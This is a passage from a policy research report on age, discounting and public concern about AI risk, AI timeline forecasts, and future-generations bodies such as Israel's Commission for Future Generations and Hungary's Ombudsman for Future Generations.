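New birth cohorts cannot explain the rise in concern among people aged 18 to 29 either. About five-twelfths of this age group in 2026 were too young for the 2021 survey. If the rest had not changed their minds, about 89% of these newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited for the group's share to rise from 31% to 55%. Most of the change must be a period effect that was stronger among the young than the old. The method used on Norwegian climate attitudes would not work here because it assumes that events affect all ages equally.

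All of these polls are American, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### The missing evidence on discounting

None of these polls measures discounting. Questions about AI's effects over the next 10 or 20 years record what people expect to happen, and someone can expect a disaster in 2046 without caring much about it now. No published study appears to have tested whether time preference, or a general habit of thinking about the future, predicts people's views on AI policy.

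The closest studies do not measure how age or time horizons relate to views of AI risk. *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight* measured whether people wanted much stricter oversight of commercial AI research, and compared this with their openness to innovation and how they expected AI to affect their finances and occupation within ten years. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used trust and perceived risk to predict support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how risky and how predictable people thought AI was.

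*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, an experiment on AI in education, measured private choices separately from policy preferences. It gave 482 of 993 participants information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools erode quantitative skills in the long run. Their beliefs about the tools became much more negative and their support for collective restrictions rose, but their own demand for the tools did not change detectably. So people may go on using a technology and still want the government to limit it. The experiment did not vary when the harm would arrive, so it does not show how much delay matters.

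### When AI could become dangerous

How much discounting could matter depends on how far away the danger is, and forecasters disagree widely about this. The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that predicts the pace of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

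METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues use this estimate as their main evidence and take it to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several simple extrapolations from recent trends then give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

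The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. Its December update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November forecast, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers. This is a good reason not to treat 2027 as settled, although it would be worse for a forecaster to ignore such surprising evidence.

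Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. The question was when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
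2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047. Multiplying the experts' chances for each date by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

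The different milestones explain only some of the disagreement. Automating AI research could come years before automating every office job at a reasonable cost. But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would meet most of the requirements of the panel's milestone. The AI Futures Project gives such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of reaching its own milestone by 2039.

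The panel also answered before METR's estimate, and the experts' near-term forecasts already looked slow. They expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

### Who would live to see it

The death rates used earlier for benefits thirty years away also show how many of today's voters would be alive on each of these dates:

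| Date | Why it matters | Alive, if 30 now | Alive, if 65 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI Futures Project's forecast | over 99% | about 98% |
| 2039 | Experts' early estimate | about 97% | about 75% |
| 2050 | Experts' median | about 94% | about a third |
| 2065 | Experts' late estimate | about 80% | under 1% |

On the shortest forecast, nearly every voter would be exposed, and differences in patience would matter little. Suppose one person discounts at 3% a year and another at 10%, a gap as wide as mortality alone should create over thirty years. Preventing a harm valued at 100 is worth 97 to the first person and 91 to the second if the harm is one year away, but 49 and 10 if it is 24 years away, in 2050.

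These dates are for capabilities, and serious harm could come much later or not at all. Public opinion depends on when voters expect the harm, and they may not share the forecasters' views. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Voters who think dangerous AI is decades away could discount it heavily even if it arrives next year.

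Even if a disaster came as soon as 2028, self-interest would give the young more reason to worry than the old, because the average 30-year-old American would lose about 50 years of life and the average 65-year-old about 20. Older people also have more reason to want AI developed quickly if it might cure the diseases of old age. In the Annenberg survey from February and March, 63% of them expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of people under 30. Self-interest might therefore lead older people to accept the risks of fast development, but in the YouGov poll they were the most likely to say that AI was moving too fast.

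### Harm that would outlast today's voters

A near-term disaster could still be mainly a loss to future people. Human extinction in 2028, for example, would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from being born. A second Quinnipiac University Poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* and published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

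Voters who fear for their own lives have a reason to want the risk of extinction from AI reduced, but possibly not by enough. A safety rule might, for example, lower that risk by one percentage point but delay AI's medical benefits by ten years. If voters count only their own lives, and not those of people born later, the lower risk is worth about ten weeks of life expectancy to a 65-year-old and about six months to a 30-year-old. The 65-year-old might well prefer the earlier cures, and the 30-year-old could reasonably make the same choice.

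AI is a long-horizon risk because its effects could be permanent, even if they begin soon. On this view, the case for representing future people depends on whether permanent harm is realistically possible. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, problems such as poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important.

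## Future-generations bodies and the powers they can hold

A future-generations body gives somebody the official job of speaking for people who do not exist yet. Because many public bodies consider the long term, *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) sets three conditions for counting a body as a proxy for future people. First, it must aim to bring their interests into decisions across many areas of policy, through regular access to the government or parliament. Second, people must actually hold the posts, and must give future people's interests at least as much weight as everyone else's combined. Third, the government or parliament must recognise the body by letting it take part in the decision-making process. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations failed the second condition for years because it still existed on paper after its members had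 left.

These conditions exclude a climate council, because it advises on a single problem and decisions about pensions or technology also affect future people. They also exclude a foresight unit, whose staff study what might happen without having to advocate for anyone. Parliamentary committees for the future are harder to classify. Their members are sitting politicians who answer to living voters, and Averchenkova and colleagues treat such committees separately. Rose, however, counts Finland's committee as a future-generations body because it advises other committees on long-term issues of every kind.

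Rose searched for future-generations bodies in the 84 countries and territories that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed as free in 2022. He found 25 set up since 1993, 16 of which still existed. He may have missed some, because he needed documents in English, French or German and mostly looked at national governments. Averchenkova and colleagues describe five commissions for future generations in the traditional kingdoms of Cameroon, which a search like Rose's could not find.

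Rose sorts the bodies into three types according to who sits on them:

- **Independent guardians (9 bodies).** Governments or parliaments choose these commissioners and ombudsmen for their expertise, and usually bar them from holding political office at the same time.
- **Internal advisory or coordinating bodies (6).** Their members are politicians or officials, as in the German parliament's advisory council on sustainable development.
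- **Stakeholder councils (10).** Their members come from businesses, unions, charities and other groups. On Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development, employers and unions hold 12 of the 24 votes and youth organisations hold two, so members have to settle the claims of living interest groups before they can advise on anyone else's.

### Soft and hard power

Some of these bodies can do little more than publish reports, while others have been able to hold up laws. Rose measures their formal capacity to influence decisions by adding up

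instruments (0–9) + hard power (0–1) + policy stages (0–5) + branches of government (0–3) + legal basis (0–3)

which gives a maximum of 21. The instruments are the things a body may do:

| Instrument | Example | Bodies with it, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Finland's Committee for the Future publishes studies of the country's long-term prospects | 25 |
| Outreach | Germany's Council for Sustainable Development holds a high-level conference every year | 24 |
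| Independent recommendations | Belgium's council issued 15 in 2022, on subjects from pesticides to how easily products can be repaired | 22 |
| Monitoring and review | The German parliament's council checks how the government assessed the sustainability of draft laws | 16 |
| Auditing | Malta's Guardian of Future Generations can obtain undisclosed information from government agencies | 5 |
| Proposing laws | Israel's commissioner initiated bills | 4 |
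| Ombudsman functions | Canada's environment commissioner receives petitions from citizens | 2 |
| Suspensive veto | Israel's commissioner could delay bills | 1 |
| Right to go to court | Hungary's ombudsman could challenge laws in the Constitutional Court | 1 |

Most of the powers that future-generations bodies can hold are soft. They are powers to advise, publish and persuade, which the addressee may ignore. Hard powers are those the addressee cannot ignore, such as delaying a decision, going to court or requiring a reasoned public reply. A suspensive veto is a power to delay a decision but not block it permanently. Israel's commissioner had one only in practice. Parliamentary committees had to invite him to discuss bills he thought would affect future generations, and the law did not say how long he could take to prepare.

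Only four of the 25 bodies, those in Israel, Hungary, Wales and Belgium, have ever held any hard power. The Welsh commissioner can make public bodies explain why they reject a recommendation, and the Belgian council can make the federal government do the same. Averchenkova and colleagues say that the Welsh commissioner is the only existing body with hard power, but Rose says that the Belgian council has it too. Luxembourg has a similar council, but its government can reject the council's advice without giving a reason.

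The rest of the score depends on the policy stages and branches of government a body can reach, and on its legal basis. All 25 bodies can try to put issues on the political agenda, 18 have a role in carrying policies out and 11 have a role in drafting them, but only Israel's commissioner had a role in adopting them. Almost all have access to the executive and eight have access to the legislature, but only Hungary's ombudsman had access to the courts. A constitutional basis earns three points, a statute two, and a regulation or rule of procedure one. The Belgian council scores 10, with three points for its instruments, one for hard power, and two each for stages, branches and its statute.

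A right to go to court adds three points to a body's score: one as an instrument, one as hard power and one for reaching the judiciary. A body can earn the same three points by holding conferences, giving advice and making recommendations, even if no one follows them. When Rose instead gave the four dimensions equal weight, the right to go to court was worth nearly twice as much as those other three powers together, but the overall results were similar. He left out staff and budgets for lack of comparable data. The score therefore measures a body's formal powers, which a government can undermine by refusing to pay for enough staff to use them.

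### The case for speaking on behalf of the unborn

The democratic argument for these bodies does not depend on voters being old or impatient. In premises, it runs:

1. Those who make a political decision should consider the interests of everyone it affects.
2. Today's decisions will affect people not yet born.
3. Those people cannot speak for themselves.
4. A proxy can speak for them.

Therefore democracies should appoint proxies for future people.

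Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. It also covers many living people, such as foreigners and children, who have to live with decisions they had no vote on and who, unlike the unborn, can say what they want. A government that can afford only one new commissioner might do better to appoint one for them. Humphreys argues in *Against future generations* that talk of future generations lets governments profess responsibility to an abstract future while avoiding urgent duties to people alive today. *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), a reply to Humphreys, draws on indigenous law and environmental jurisprudence to argue that we have responsibilities to future generations.

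Even if we should consider future people's interests, that does not settle who should come first when money is short. Present and future interests often coincide, as with cleaner air. When they conflict, a hungry child's need is certain and immediate, while a proxy can only estimate what people will need in 2150. This is a good argument against giving the unborn priority, but not against considering them at all. It also suggests that a national proxy's remit may be too narrow. One of the experts interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues points out that most people born between now and 2100 will be born in poorer parts of the world, and a rich country's commissioner has no duty to speak for them.

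It is hard to deny that today's decisions affect people not yet born. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, gives the example of emissions that commit the planet to losing the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, raising sea levels by up to fifteen metres over several centuries. People living on the coast in 2400 could not undo this, however well they governed themselves.

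A proxy for future generations only needs to ask what conditions people will face in, say, 2400, whoever they turn out to be. It does not have to compare one person's life under two policies, so it can avoid what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so a different climate policy would eventually lead to different people being born. Somebody living in a flooded city in 2400 might never have existed without the emissions that flooded it, so it is not obvious that those emissions made them worse off.

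The philosopher Anja Karnein, whose objections Gardiner quotes and answers, thinks that future people need protection only from extreme harm. By this she means harm that permanently forces them to put most of their creative energies into avoiding disasters their predecessors caused. Short of that, she thinks they can look after their own interests. She also thinks it is fairly clear which policies risk such harm, so she considers institutions with specific goals more promising than bodies with open-ended mandates.

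Gardiner replies by imagining a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving economy and a healthy environment, runs both down for its own comfort, and stops just short of Karnein's threshold. Its successors are much poorer but can get by. Most people would say the squandering generation had wronged them, so the threshold seems too high. On the second point, he notes that scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck, and that they took a long time to investigate climate change thoroughly even though it was a political issue by the mid-1960s.

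These cases are a good reason to search broadly for new threats, but a foresight unit could do that. The case for a proxy also depends on the claim that knowing about a threat is not enough, because the people who would suffer cannot press for action. Gardiner illustrates this with a model in which each generation can take modest benefits for itself and leave severe harm to later ones. If each generation cares only about its own time, it will do so, and the fourth will suffer the harm left by the three before it.

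Barnfield's experiment showed that real voters care at least somewhat about future generations, so living people can speak for the unborn to some extent without an official proxy. But they can stop when doing so becomes expensive, which is a reason to appoint one.

### Whether a proxy can know what to say

The claim that a proxy can speak for future people is the most doubtful of the four. Their wishes are unknown and will conflict, as ours do. Even people who want to protect future generations disagree about what that requires. The economists John Broome and Duncan Foley have proposed a world climate bank that would finance emissions cuts by borrowing and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt, on the grounds that future people will get most of the benefit and will probably be richer. Gardiner worries that such a bank could encourage the present generation to exploit later ones.

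One reply is that a proxy can stick to what nearly everyone will need. Averchenkova and colleagues list clean air, food, water and a healthy environment, and think it safe to assume that people will also value security and self-determination. Another is that a proxy can keep options open, as Israel's commissioner said he tried to do by preserving the widest possible range of future choices instead of deciding what future people would want. Both approaches work well against irreversible damage, such as poisoning an aquifer. They help less with the climate bank, because debt and warming each restrict what later governments can do.

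Future people also cannot dismiss a proxy who represents them badly. Rose adopts the political scientist Andrew Rehfeld's view that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as standing in for a group. For a proxy, that audience is the government or parliament, so the politicians the proxy should be criticising decide who speaks for future people.

Whether a representative is accepted also usually depends on a shared idea of who is suitable. *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature* (Lawrence, 2022) recounts an example from Karnein in which members of the World Trade Organization could accept a country's military chief as its representative, but not the manager of a local convenience store. It is much less clear whether a scientist, a judge or a retired minister would be suitable to represent people living in 2150.

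Karnein fears that living people will present their own opinions as the interests of the future, and that these will crowd out real interests of present citizens. Gardiner answers that every institution can be biased or overreach, that checks and transparency can limit this, and that the living can always overturn a practice that harms them. His answer reassures the living more than it helps the unborn, who can do nothing about a proxy who misrepresents them. Some scholars would add citizens' panels to study and discuss each issue, which might expose a proxy's personal bias, but the panels' members would also be alive today.

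These doubts should limit a proxy's powers. Because a proxy has to guess what future people want, it has a weak claim to block a decision permanently. It has a much stronger claim to make a government wait or explain itself, especially before the government does something irreversible.

### What the public supports

A proxy also needs the support of living people, who can abolish it. *Potential Institutions for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, 2024) reports a survey on ten proposals, with about 1,000 adults in each of Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States. A publicly funded expert council, which would analyse how government actions affect future generations and recommend what to do, was the most popular proposal in five countries and the fourth most popular in the United States. People also liked reserved seats in parliament for members under 35, compulsory debates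 on how new laws would affect future generations, and a right to sue the government on their behalf.

In every country, the two least popular proposals were lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for programmes that mainly benefit them, which is the principle behind the climate bank.

Younger people were more supportive of the proposals in Italy, Sweden and the United States, older people were more supportive in India and Nigeria, and there was no clear age gap in Brazil. Parents were slightly more supportive in every country. Telling people that better representation of future generations would probably mean paying more had no detectable effect on their answers, though Fairbrother accepts that a one-sentence message may have been too weak. The participants came from online panels, and those in India and Nigeria were disproportionately young, urban and educated, so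 the differences between countries are unreliable.

*Mapping and Increasing Americans’ Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a weighted sample of 1,000 American adults in July 2024 about 20 policies and institutions meant to help future generations. Even the least popular had 69.9% support. The two proposals closest to a future-generations body ranked near the bottom, with 72.8% support for an external expert council and 71.0% for a semi-autonomous think tank that would defend future generations' rights. Among Republicans, 58% supported the think tank.

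All these figures probably overstate support, because Law and colleagues chose the 20 most popular of 50 proposals from a pilot survey and offered no neutral answer. Even so, a second sample of 1,000 Americans underestimated public support for the 20 proposals by 28 to 46 percentage points. If politicians make the same mistake, they may overestimate the electoral risk of creating such a body.

Trust may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Fairbrother found that people who trusted existing institutions more were also more supportive of new ones for future generations, so a new body may appeal least to people who doubt that governments will keep long-term promises. A right to sue might appeal to some of these people. It was especially popular in poorer countries, where Fairbrother suggests that people may see courts as a check on politicians they distrust.

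Neither survey included a question on whether an unelected official should be able to delay a law. The closest proposal was the compulsory debate, which was popular even though its description included a warning that it might slow the passing of new laws.

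## Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 to 2006

Of the 25 future-generations bodies that Rose found, only Israel's has ever been able to delay bills. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created the office on 19 March 2001 by amending the law that governs its procedures. Yosef Lapid, of a small liberal party, had proposed the bill with five colleagues. The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, a brochure by the office itself, reprints the bill's explanatory notes. According to these notes, politicians tend to deal with whatever worries their voters now and leave the rest to another government or Knesset. The notes do not mention voters' age. Their examples of danger include polluted soil and air, damaged pension funds and genetic engineering. They also suggest that an early review might have prevented the Millennium Bug, a fault in how older software stored dates.

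Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, became Commissioner in November 2001 for a five-year term. He had been legal adviser to the committee that prepared the bill. Rose and Hoffmann report that he had up to four staff and a yearly budget of 2 million shekels, or about €400,000.

The rules gave the Commissioner some independence. A panel of three members of parliament and three academics had to recommend at least two candidates, none of them recently active in party politics, and the Speaker chose one. The Speaker could dismiss the Commissioner only for misconduct, incapacity or a criminal conviction, and needed the consent of the House Committee, which handles the Knesset's internal affairs. But a second term depended on the Speaker, so a Commissioner who wanted one had a reason to avoid making enemies.

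The Knesset's amendment, *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), lists twelve fields, including the environment, health, the economy, education and technology, but not foreign or security policy. A parliamentary committee could add other matters, but Shoham treated these two as outside his remit. Ministers could also refuse him information that might endanger national security or foreign relations. This was a large gap, because Israel's security decisions can bind later generations for decades.

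The commission's mandate included technology, but it seems to have done little in that area. The brochure's list of activities has only one entry under science and technology, which is support for a national council to advise the government on civilian research. The list includes no attempt to restrict a risky technology.

### How the office handled a bill

The procedure for an ordinary bill had five steps:

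1. The Knesset's secretariat sent the Commissioner every bill that reached the parliament.
2. He picked out those he thought would considerably affect future generations and told the Speaker, who told the chairs of the relevant committees.
3. Each chair had to invite him to the committee's discussion and agree a date that left reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion.
4. He presented his view to the committee, which could ignore it.
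5. If he had written an opinion, a summary went to the full Knesset along with the bill.

According to the brochure, Shoham did not need to submit an opinion if the committee had already agreed changes with him. A chair could therefore keep a critical summary from being attached to a bill by amending the bill first. This gave Shoham some bargaining power even though his advice was not binding.

He could also demand information from ministries, local authorities and state-owned companies. Rose and Hoffmann say he passed some of it to campaigners, academics and journalists to pressure politicians. They and the brochure say he could initiate bills, but the amendment mentions only opinions, recommendations and advice. He presumably needed a member of parliament to introduce any bill.

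### The power to delay

Rose and Hoffmann consider step 3 equivalent to a suspensive veto. In their account, the Commissioner decided how much time he needed, so he could delay a bill by taking longer over his opinion. This would have mattered most for legislation tied to the budget, because a government that needs a law by a fixed date might make concessions to avoid a month's delay.

The Hebrew text of the Knesset amendment gives the Commissioner less power than this, because it lets the committee's chair decide how much time is reasonable. The brochure's unofficial English translation says only "at his discretion", which readers could easily take to mean the Commissioner's discretion. Shoham could ask for a month, but a chair could lawfully decide that a week was enough, so his power to delay depended partly on whether chairs accepted his requests.

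Shoham seldom used this power, and when he did, he used it behind the scenes. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying that a Commissioner who caused delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". Rose and Hoffmann point out that the Knesset could change the law by a simple majority, so any legislator he angered might vote to abolish the Commission.

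Shoham made the best-documented threat to get a law passed that would integrate disabled children into ordinary schools. Rose and Hoffmann report that he informally threatened government representatives with a delay, and that the law passed swiftly. They do not say which bill he threatened to delay, but it was presumably another one that the government wanted quickly, since delaying the integration law would have defeated his purpose.

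If so, a power to delay one law could help speed up another. This would make the power more useful than it first appears, but legislators might also resent it more if they suspected that a request for more time had little to do with preparing an opinion.

The law on disabled children is also a strange success for an office meant to represent future generations. Shoham defined these as people not yet born, but he agreed to speak for living children too. Disabled children have parents who can vote and campaign, so the law might have passed without him, though perhaps more slowly.

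### How much the office achieved

Shoham gave his own figures to the House Committee on 23 November 2010, four years after leaving office. The minutes, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), differ from the later summary in one important respect:

| Recorded output | Shoham, 2010 | Rose and Hoffmann, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues handled | 273 | 273 |
| Position papers (Shoham's figure includes opinions) | 145 | 145 |
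| Bills in which the office intervened | 93 | not given |
| Recommendations on legislation | 73 | not given |
| Legislative initiatives | not given | 166, of which 93 successful |

Shoham's 93 bills and 73 recommendations add up to 166, the total number of initiatives. The 93 "successful" initiatives may therefore just be the bills in which the office intervened, whatever happened to them afterwards. In that case, the apparent success rate of 56% is only the share of initiatives that involved bills.

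The commission's influence is also hard to judge from the totals. Over five years, 273 issues is about one a week, a lot for such a small staff, so many of the interventions were probably brief.

Some of the successes that Shoham and Rose and Hoffmann describe are more substantial, including protection of the coastline, a law on air pollution and a campaign against childhood obesity that led to new legislation. Shoham also said that his office had started the Knesset's move towards a higher retirement age, and had won a fight worth 45 billion shekels to keep the national railway's assets for developing the railway. But he often worked with campaigners and academics, so his contribution is hard to separate from theirs.

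Much of the evidence also comes from people attached to the office. Rose and Hoffmann list seven sources on Israel. Shoham wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Aharon Ariel Lavi wrote a fourth. Lavi spoke for the national student union at the 2010 meeting, where he argued for keeping the office.

The commission's critics, who were not neutral either, made their case at a Knesset House Committee meeting on 30 October 2006 (*פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2006). Dalia Itzik, who had become Speaker that year, complained that she had not received a single paper in 14 years as a member, although the office had existed for only five of those years. David Azoulay, who chaired the Interior Committee, said he had hardly used it. Itzik also quoted Avraham Poraz, one of the original bill's sponsors, as calling the office a failure.

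Her predecessor as Speaker, Reuven Rivlin, also had criticisms, but he replied that the law was meant to confront members of parliament, not to help them. By that standard, their complaints prove little. Still, papers that members never read can hardly have changed their votes. Another sign of indifference is that the chair was the only member listed as present when Shoham presented his annual report to a House subcommittee in August 2004, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 3 מישיבת ועדת המשנה* (2004).

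Researchers could partly settle the question by comparing bills before and after Shoham's opinions, since the law required summaries of his opinions to accompany the bills. This would be better evidence than counting papers, though it would miss changes he negotiated in private and would not show whether a committee would have made the same amendments anyway.

### How the office ended

Shoham's term ended in November 2006. The law required the Speaker, Itzik, to appoint a successor, and a member of staff to fill in if the post fell vacant. Itzik instead backed a bill to abolish the office, proposed by Avigdor Yitzhaki, the governing coalition's chair. On 30 October the House Committee voted 15 to 4 to let the bill skip the usual 45-day wait before its first debate.

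Yitzhaki said a better law would follow soon. Rivlin suggested appointing someone temporarily while the Knesset revised the existing law. Neither happened, so the old law remained in force and the post stayed empty.

This explains why sources disagree about when the office ended. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development dates its end to 2006, as does *Institutions for a Sustainable Future* (2021), a chapter by Shoham and Friederike Kurre. Rose and Hoffmann say it was formally abolished in 2010. Knesset minutes show that on 23 November 2010 the law still provided for a Commissioner, although nobody held the post. The House Committee then voted 4 to 1 for a repeal bill by Yariv Levin and Moshe Gafni, but this only sent the bill to its first reading.

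The office therefore stopped working in 2006 but was not formally abolished until the last weeks of 2010 at the earliest. It had certainly been abolished by 2021, when five Knesset members proposed a new commission in *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021).

Gafni argued for repeal on the grounds that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post vacant, and ought to respect it. But the Knesset could also have complied by appointing a Commissioner.

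### Cost and resentment

In 2006 Itzik called the cost of the office intolerable and complained about salaries and outside consultants' bills. Yitzhaki put its budget for the next year at 5 million shekels, while Shoham put it at 2.3 million for six posts, including his own. When a member asked Shoham to explain the difference, he replied only that the matter was very clear and that his unit was very small, according to the Knesset minutes. Itzik also said that the staff would move to other jobs, which would have reduced the saving. By 2010 the post had been empty for four years, so cost was a reason not to revive the office but could not have been a pressing reason to abolish it.

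Members' resentment explains the repeal better. Levin, who sponsored the bill and chaired the House Committee, told the 2010 meeting that the dispute was largely ideological. He wanted forecasts of how laws would affect future generations, but thought the Knesset's research centre could provide them. He objected to an appointed official telling elected members what to do. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but not with the oracle of Delphi. Gafni complained that members already had to answer to legal advisers, the state auditor and the High Court.

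Supporters replied that the Commissioner had no power to compel anyone. They also pointed out that the research centre could supply facts but was not allowed to take a position, so nobody there could argue for future generations. Levin answered that he was free to reject the Commissioner's advice, but that publicly disagreeing with a supposedly objective expert put him at a disadvantage.

Levin had identified a real drawback of such an office, but the office would have been useless if members could ignore it without consequence. His stronger point was that Shoham's recommendations involved value judgements, and voters who disagreed could not remove him. A forecast might show how many people a new railway would serve, for example, but not whether it deserved the money more than a hospital.

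Another argument for repeal was that the office had become unnecessary. Rachel Adatto, of the opposition party Kadima, said that the Knesset now had many environmentally minded members and that the environment ministry had grown stronger. This was a reasonable argument against another environmental watchdog, but it did not apply to most of the twelve fields in the Commissioner's mandate.

Political interests may have mattered too. Shoham said the campaign against the office began after his support for long-term policies hurt people with particular interests. In 2006 the opposition member Zehava Galon said some in the coalition disliked the office's interventions on the budget. Both were defending the office, but Shoham had openly clashed with the coalition by demanding a multi-year budget.

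Rose and Hoffmann conclude that the office's own strength led to its demise. Shelly Yachimovich, a Knesset member who opposed the 2006 bill, thought its main problem was a complete lack of authority. Shoham's concessions in 2010 help explain how both views could be partly right. He told the House Committee that he would accept losing his power to delay bills and even his right to be invited to discussions. Levin still wanted to abolish the office because he objected most to an unelected official giving public advice.

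## Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations

Hungary's parliament created an office for future generations in 2007, the year after Israel's stopped operating. The new commissioner was an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public authorities. His field was much narrower than Shoham's, but his powers were stronger and his staff of 35 was much larger.

*An Institution for a Sustainable Future* (Debisso and Szabó, 2021) traces the office to a draft bill that the campaign group Védegylet ("Protect the Future") put forward in May 2000. László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, wrote the bill. Politicians were indifferent at first, so in November Védegylet and other groups set up a "shadow" ombudsman, which took on cases under the draft's rules and published annual reports. Two attempts to get the bill through parliament failed. Sólyom became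 President of Hungary in 2005, and Debisso and Szabó consider his support indispensable to what followed. In November 2007 parliament voted almost unanimously to create the office. On 26 May 2008 it elected Sólyom's nominee, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, for a six-year term.

### Strong powers in a narrow field

Despite its name, the office was legally responsible for the environment. In *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, Krajnyák (2023) points out that the constitution of the time guaranteed a right to a healthy environment but did not mention future generations. The 2007 law required the commissioner to protect that right, and mentioned the quality of life of future generations only in connection with local authorities' long-term plans. Candidates had to be outstanding scholars of environmental law or have at least ten years' practice in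 it. Limiting the office to one field may have made it easier for all five parties to accept its powers, since most ministers had little to fear from it.

Fülöp interpreted the field broadly. He investigated the suspension of passenger trains on minor railway lines, for example, because transport affects the environment. But he could not have taken up pension reform on the same grounds.

The *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010), by Hungary's commissioner, describes his powers and early cases. Anyone could complain to him, though usually only after trying every other administrative remedy.

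| Power | Early example |
|---|---|
| Investigate complaints and call on authorities to act | Officials measured the noise from a fibreboard factory in Mohács after he found that they had failed for years to deal with it |
| Examine local development plans | A municipality agreed to assess the environmental effects of denser housing on former railway land in Budapest |
| Suspend administrative decisions | He asked the council that managed state property to suspend a decision on regional waterworks until he had finished investigating |
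| Start or join lawsuits | He joined a lawsuit over smoke from the Borsod Metal Works |
| Challenge laws in the Constitutional Court | He asked the court to annul looser noise rules for festivals |

He could also call on a polluter to stop breaking the law and, if that failed, ask a court to intervene.

Fülöp's findings were not binding, but he could suspend a decision and go to court. The other side could still dispute his right to use these powers. In the waterworks case, he had to defend his authority to get involved at all, and he argued that the running of water companies affects the right to a healthy environment.

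Unlike Israel's commissioner, Fülöp could not hold up a bill. Ministries usually sent him the most important environmental drafts for comment, but he sometimes heard of them only informally. His hard powers applied after parliament had passed a law or an official had made a decision.

### Activity and effect

Fülöp's first report covers about a year and a half from his election, but its statistics begin only when the office opened at the end of 2008. They therefore cover about thirteen months:

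| Recorded activity to the end of 2009 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints handled | 422 |
| Investigations opened | 271 |
| Investigations completed | 97 |
| Formal statements issued | 37 |
| Findings of impropriety | 26 |
| Consultations on draft laws | 81 |
| Proposals to adopt or amend laws | 17 |

The office had made one finding of impropriety for every 16 complaints, partly because nearly two-thirds of its investigations were still open. A finding did not guarantee a remedy. When Fülöp objected to the demolition of historic buildings next to a World Heritage site in Budapest, the city accepted part of his statement and the district council rejected it.

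His clearest success was in a dispute over a military radar station on Tubes, a hill near the city of Pécs. The site was in a protected zone around the source of drinking water for 160,000 people. A court in Budapest had ruled that special rules for military construction overrode the rules protecting the water. Fülöp asked the Supreme Court to review that judgment, and the Supreme Court annulled the building licence. The defence minister then announced that the radar would not go on Tubes. Local people had been protesting for years, so Fülöp does not deserve all the credit, but the project had just survived a court challenge when he stepped in.

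His influence on the Borsod Metal Works case is harder to judge. A court banned the factory from operating because of its fumes, but the judgment was not yet final when Fülöp reported it, and the plaintiffs might have won without him.

Fülöp also sometimes succeeded through persuasion. During a smog alert in January 2009, the mayor of Budapest banned some traffic but said nobody could be punished for ignoring the ban. Fülöp published a list of the penalties he thought already applied. The mayor disagreed with his reading of the law but asked for an amendment to clarify it. When smog threatened again in 2010, the mayor asked Fülöp's office for legal advice in advance.

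Fülöp sometimes lost even when he had powerful allies. He objected to a bill that would let officials excuse energy producers from pumping used thermal water back underground. Parliament's environment committee backed him unanimously and the President vetoed the bill. Parliament still passed it, even though there had been near-unanimous support for creating his office.
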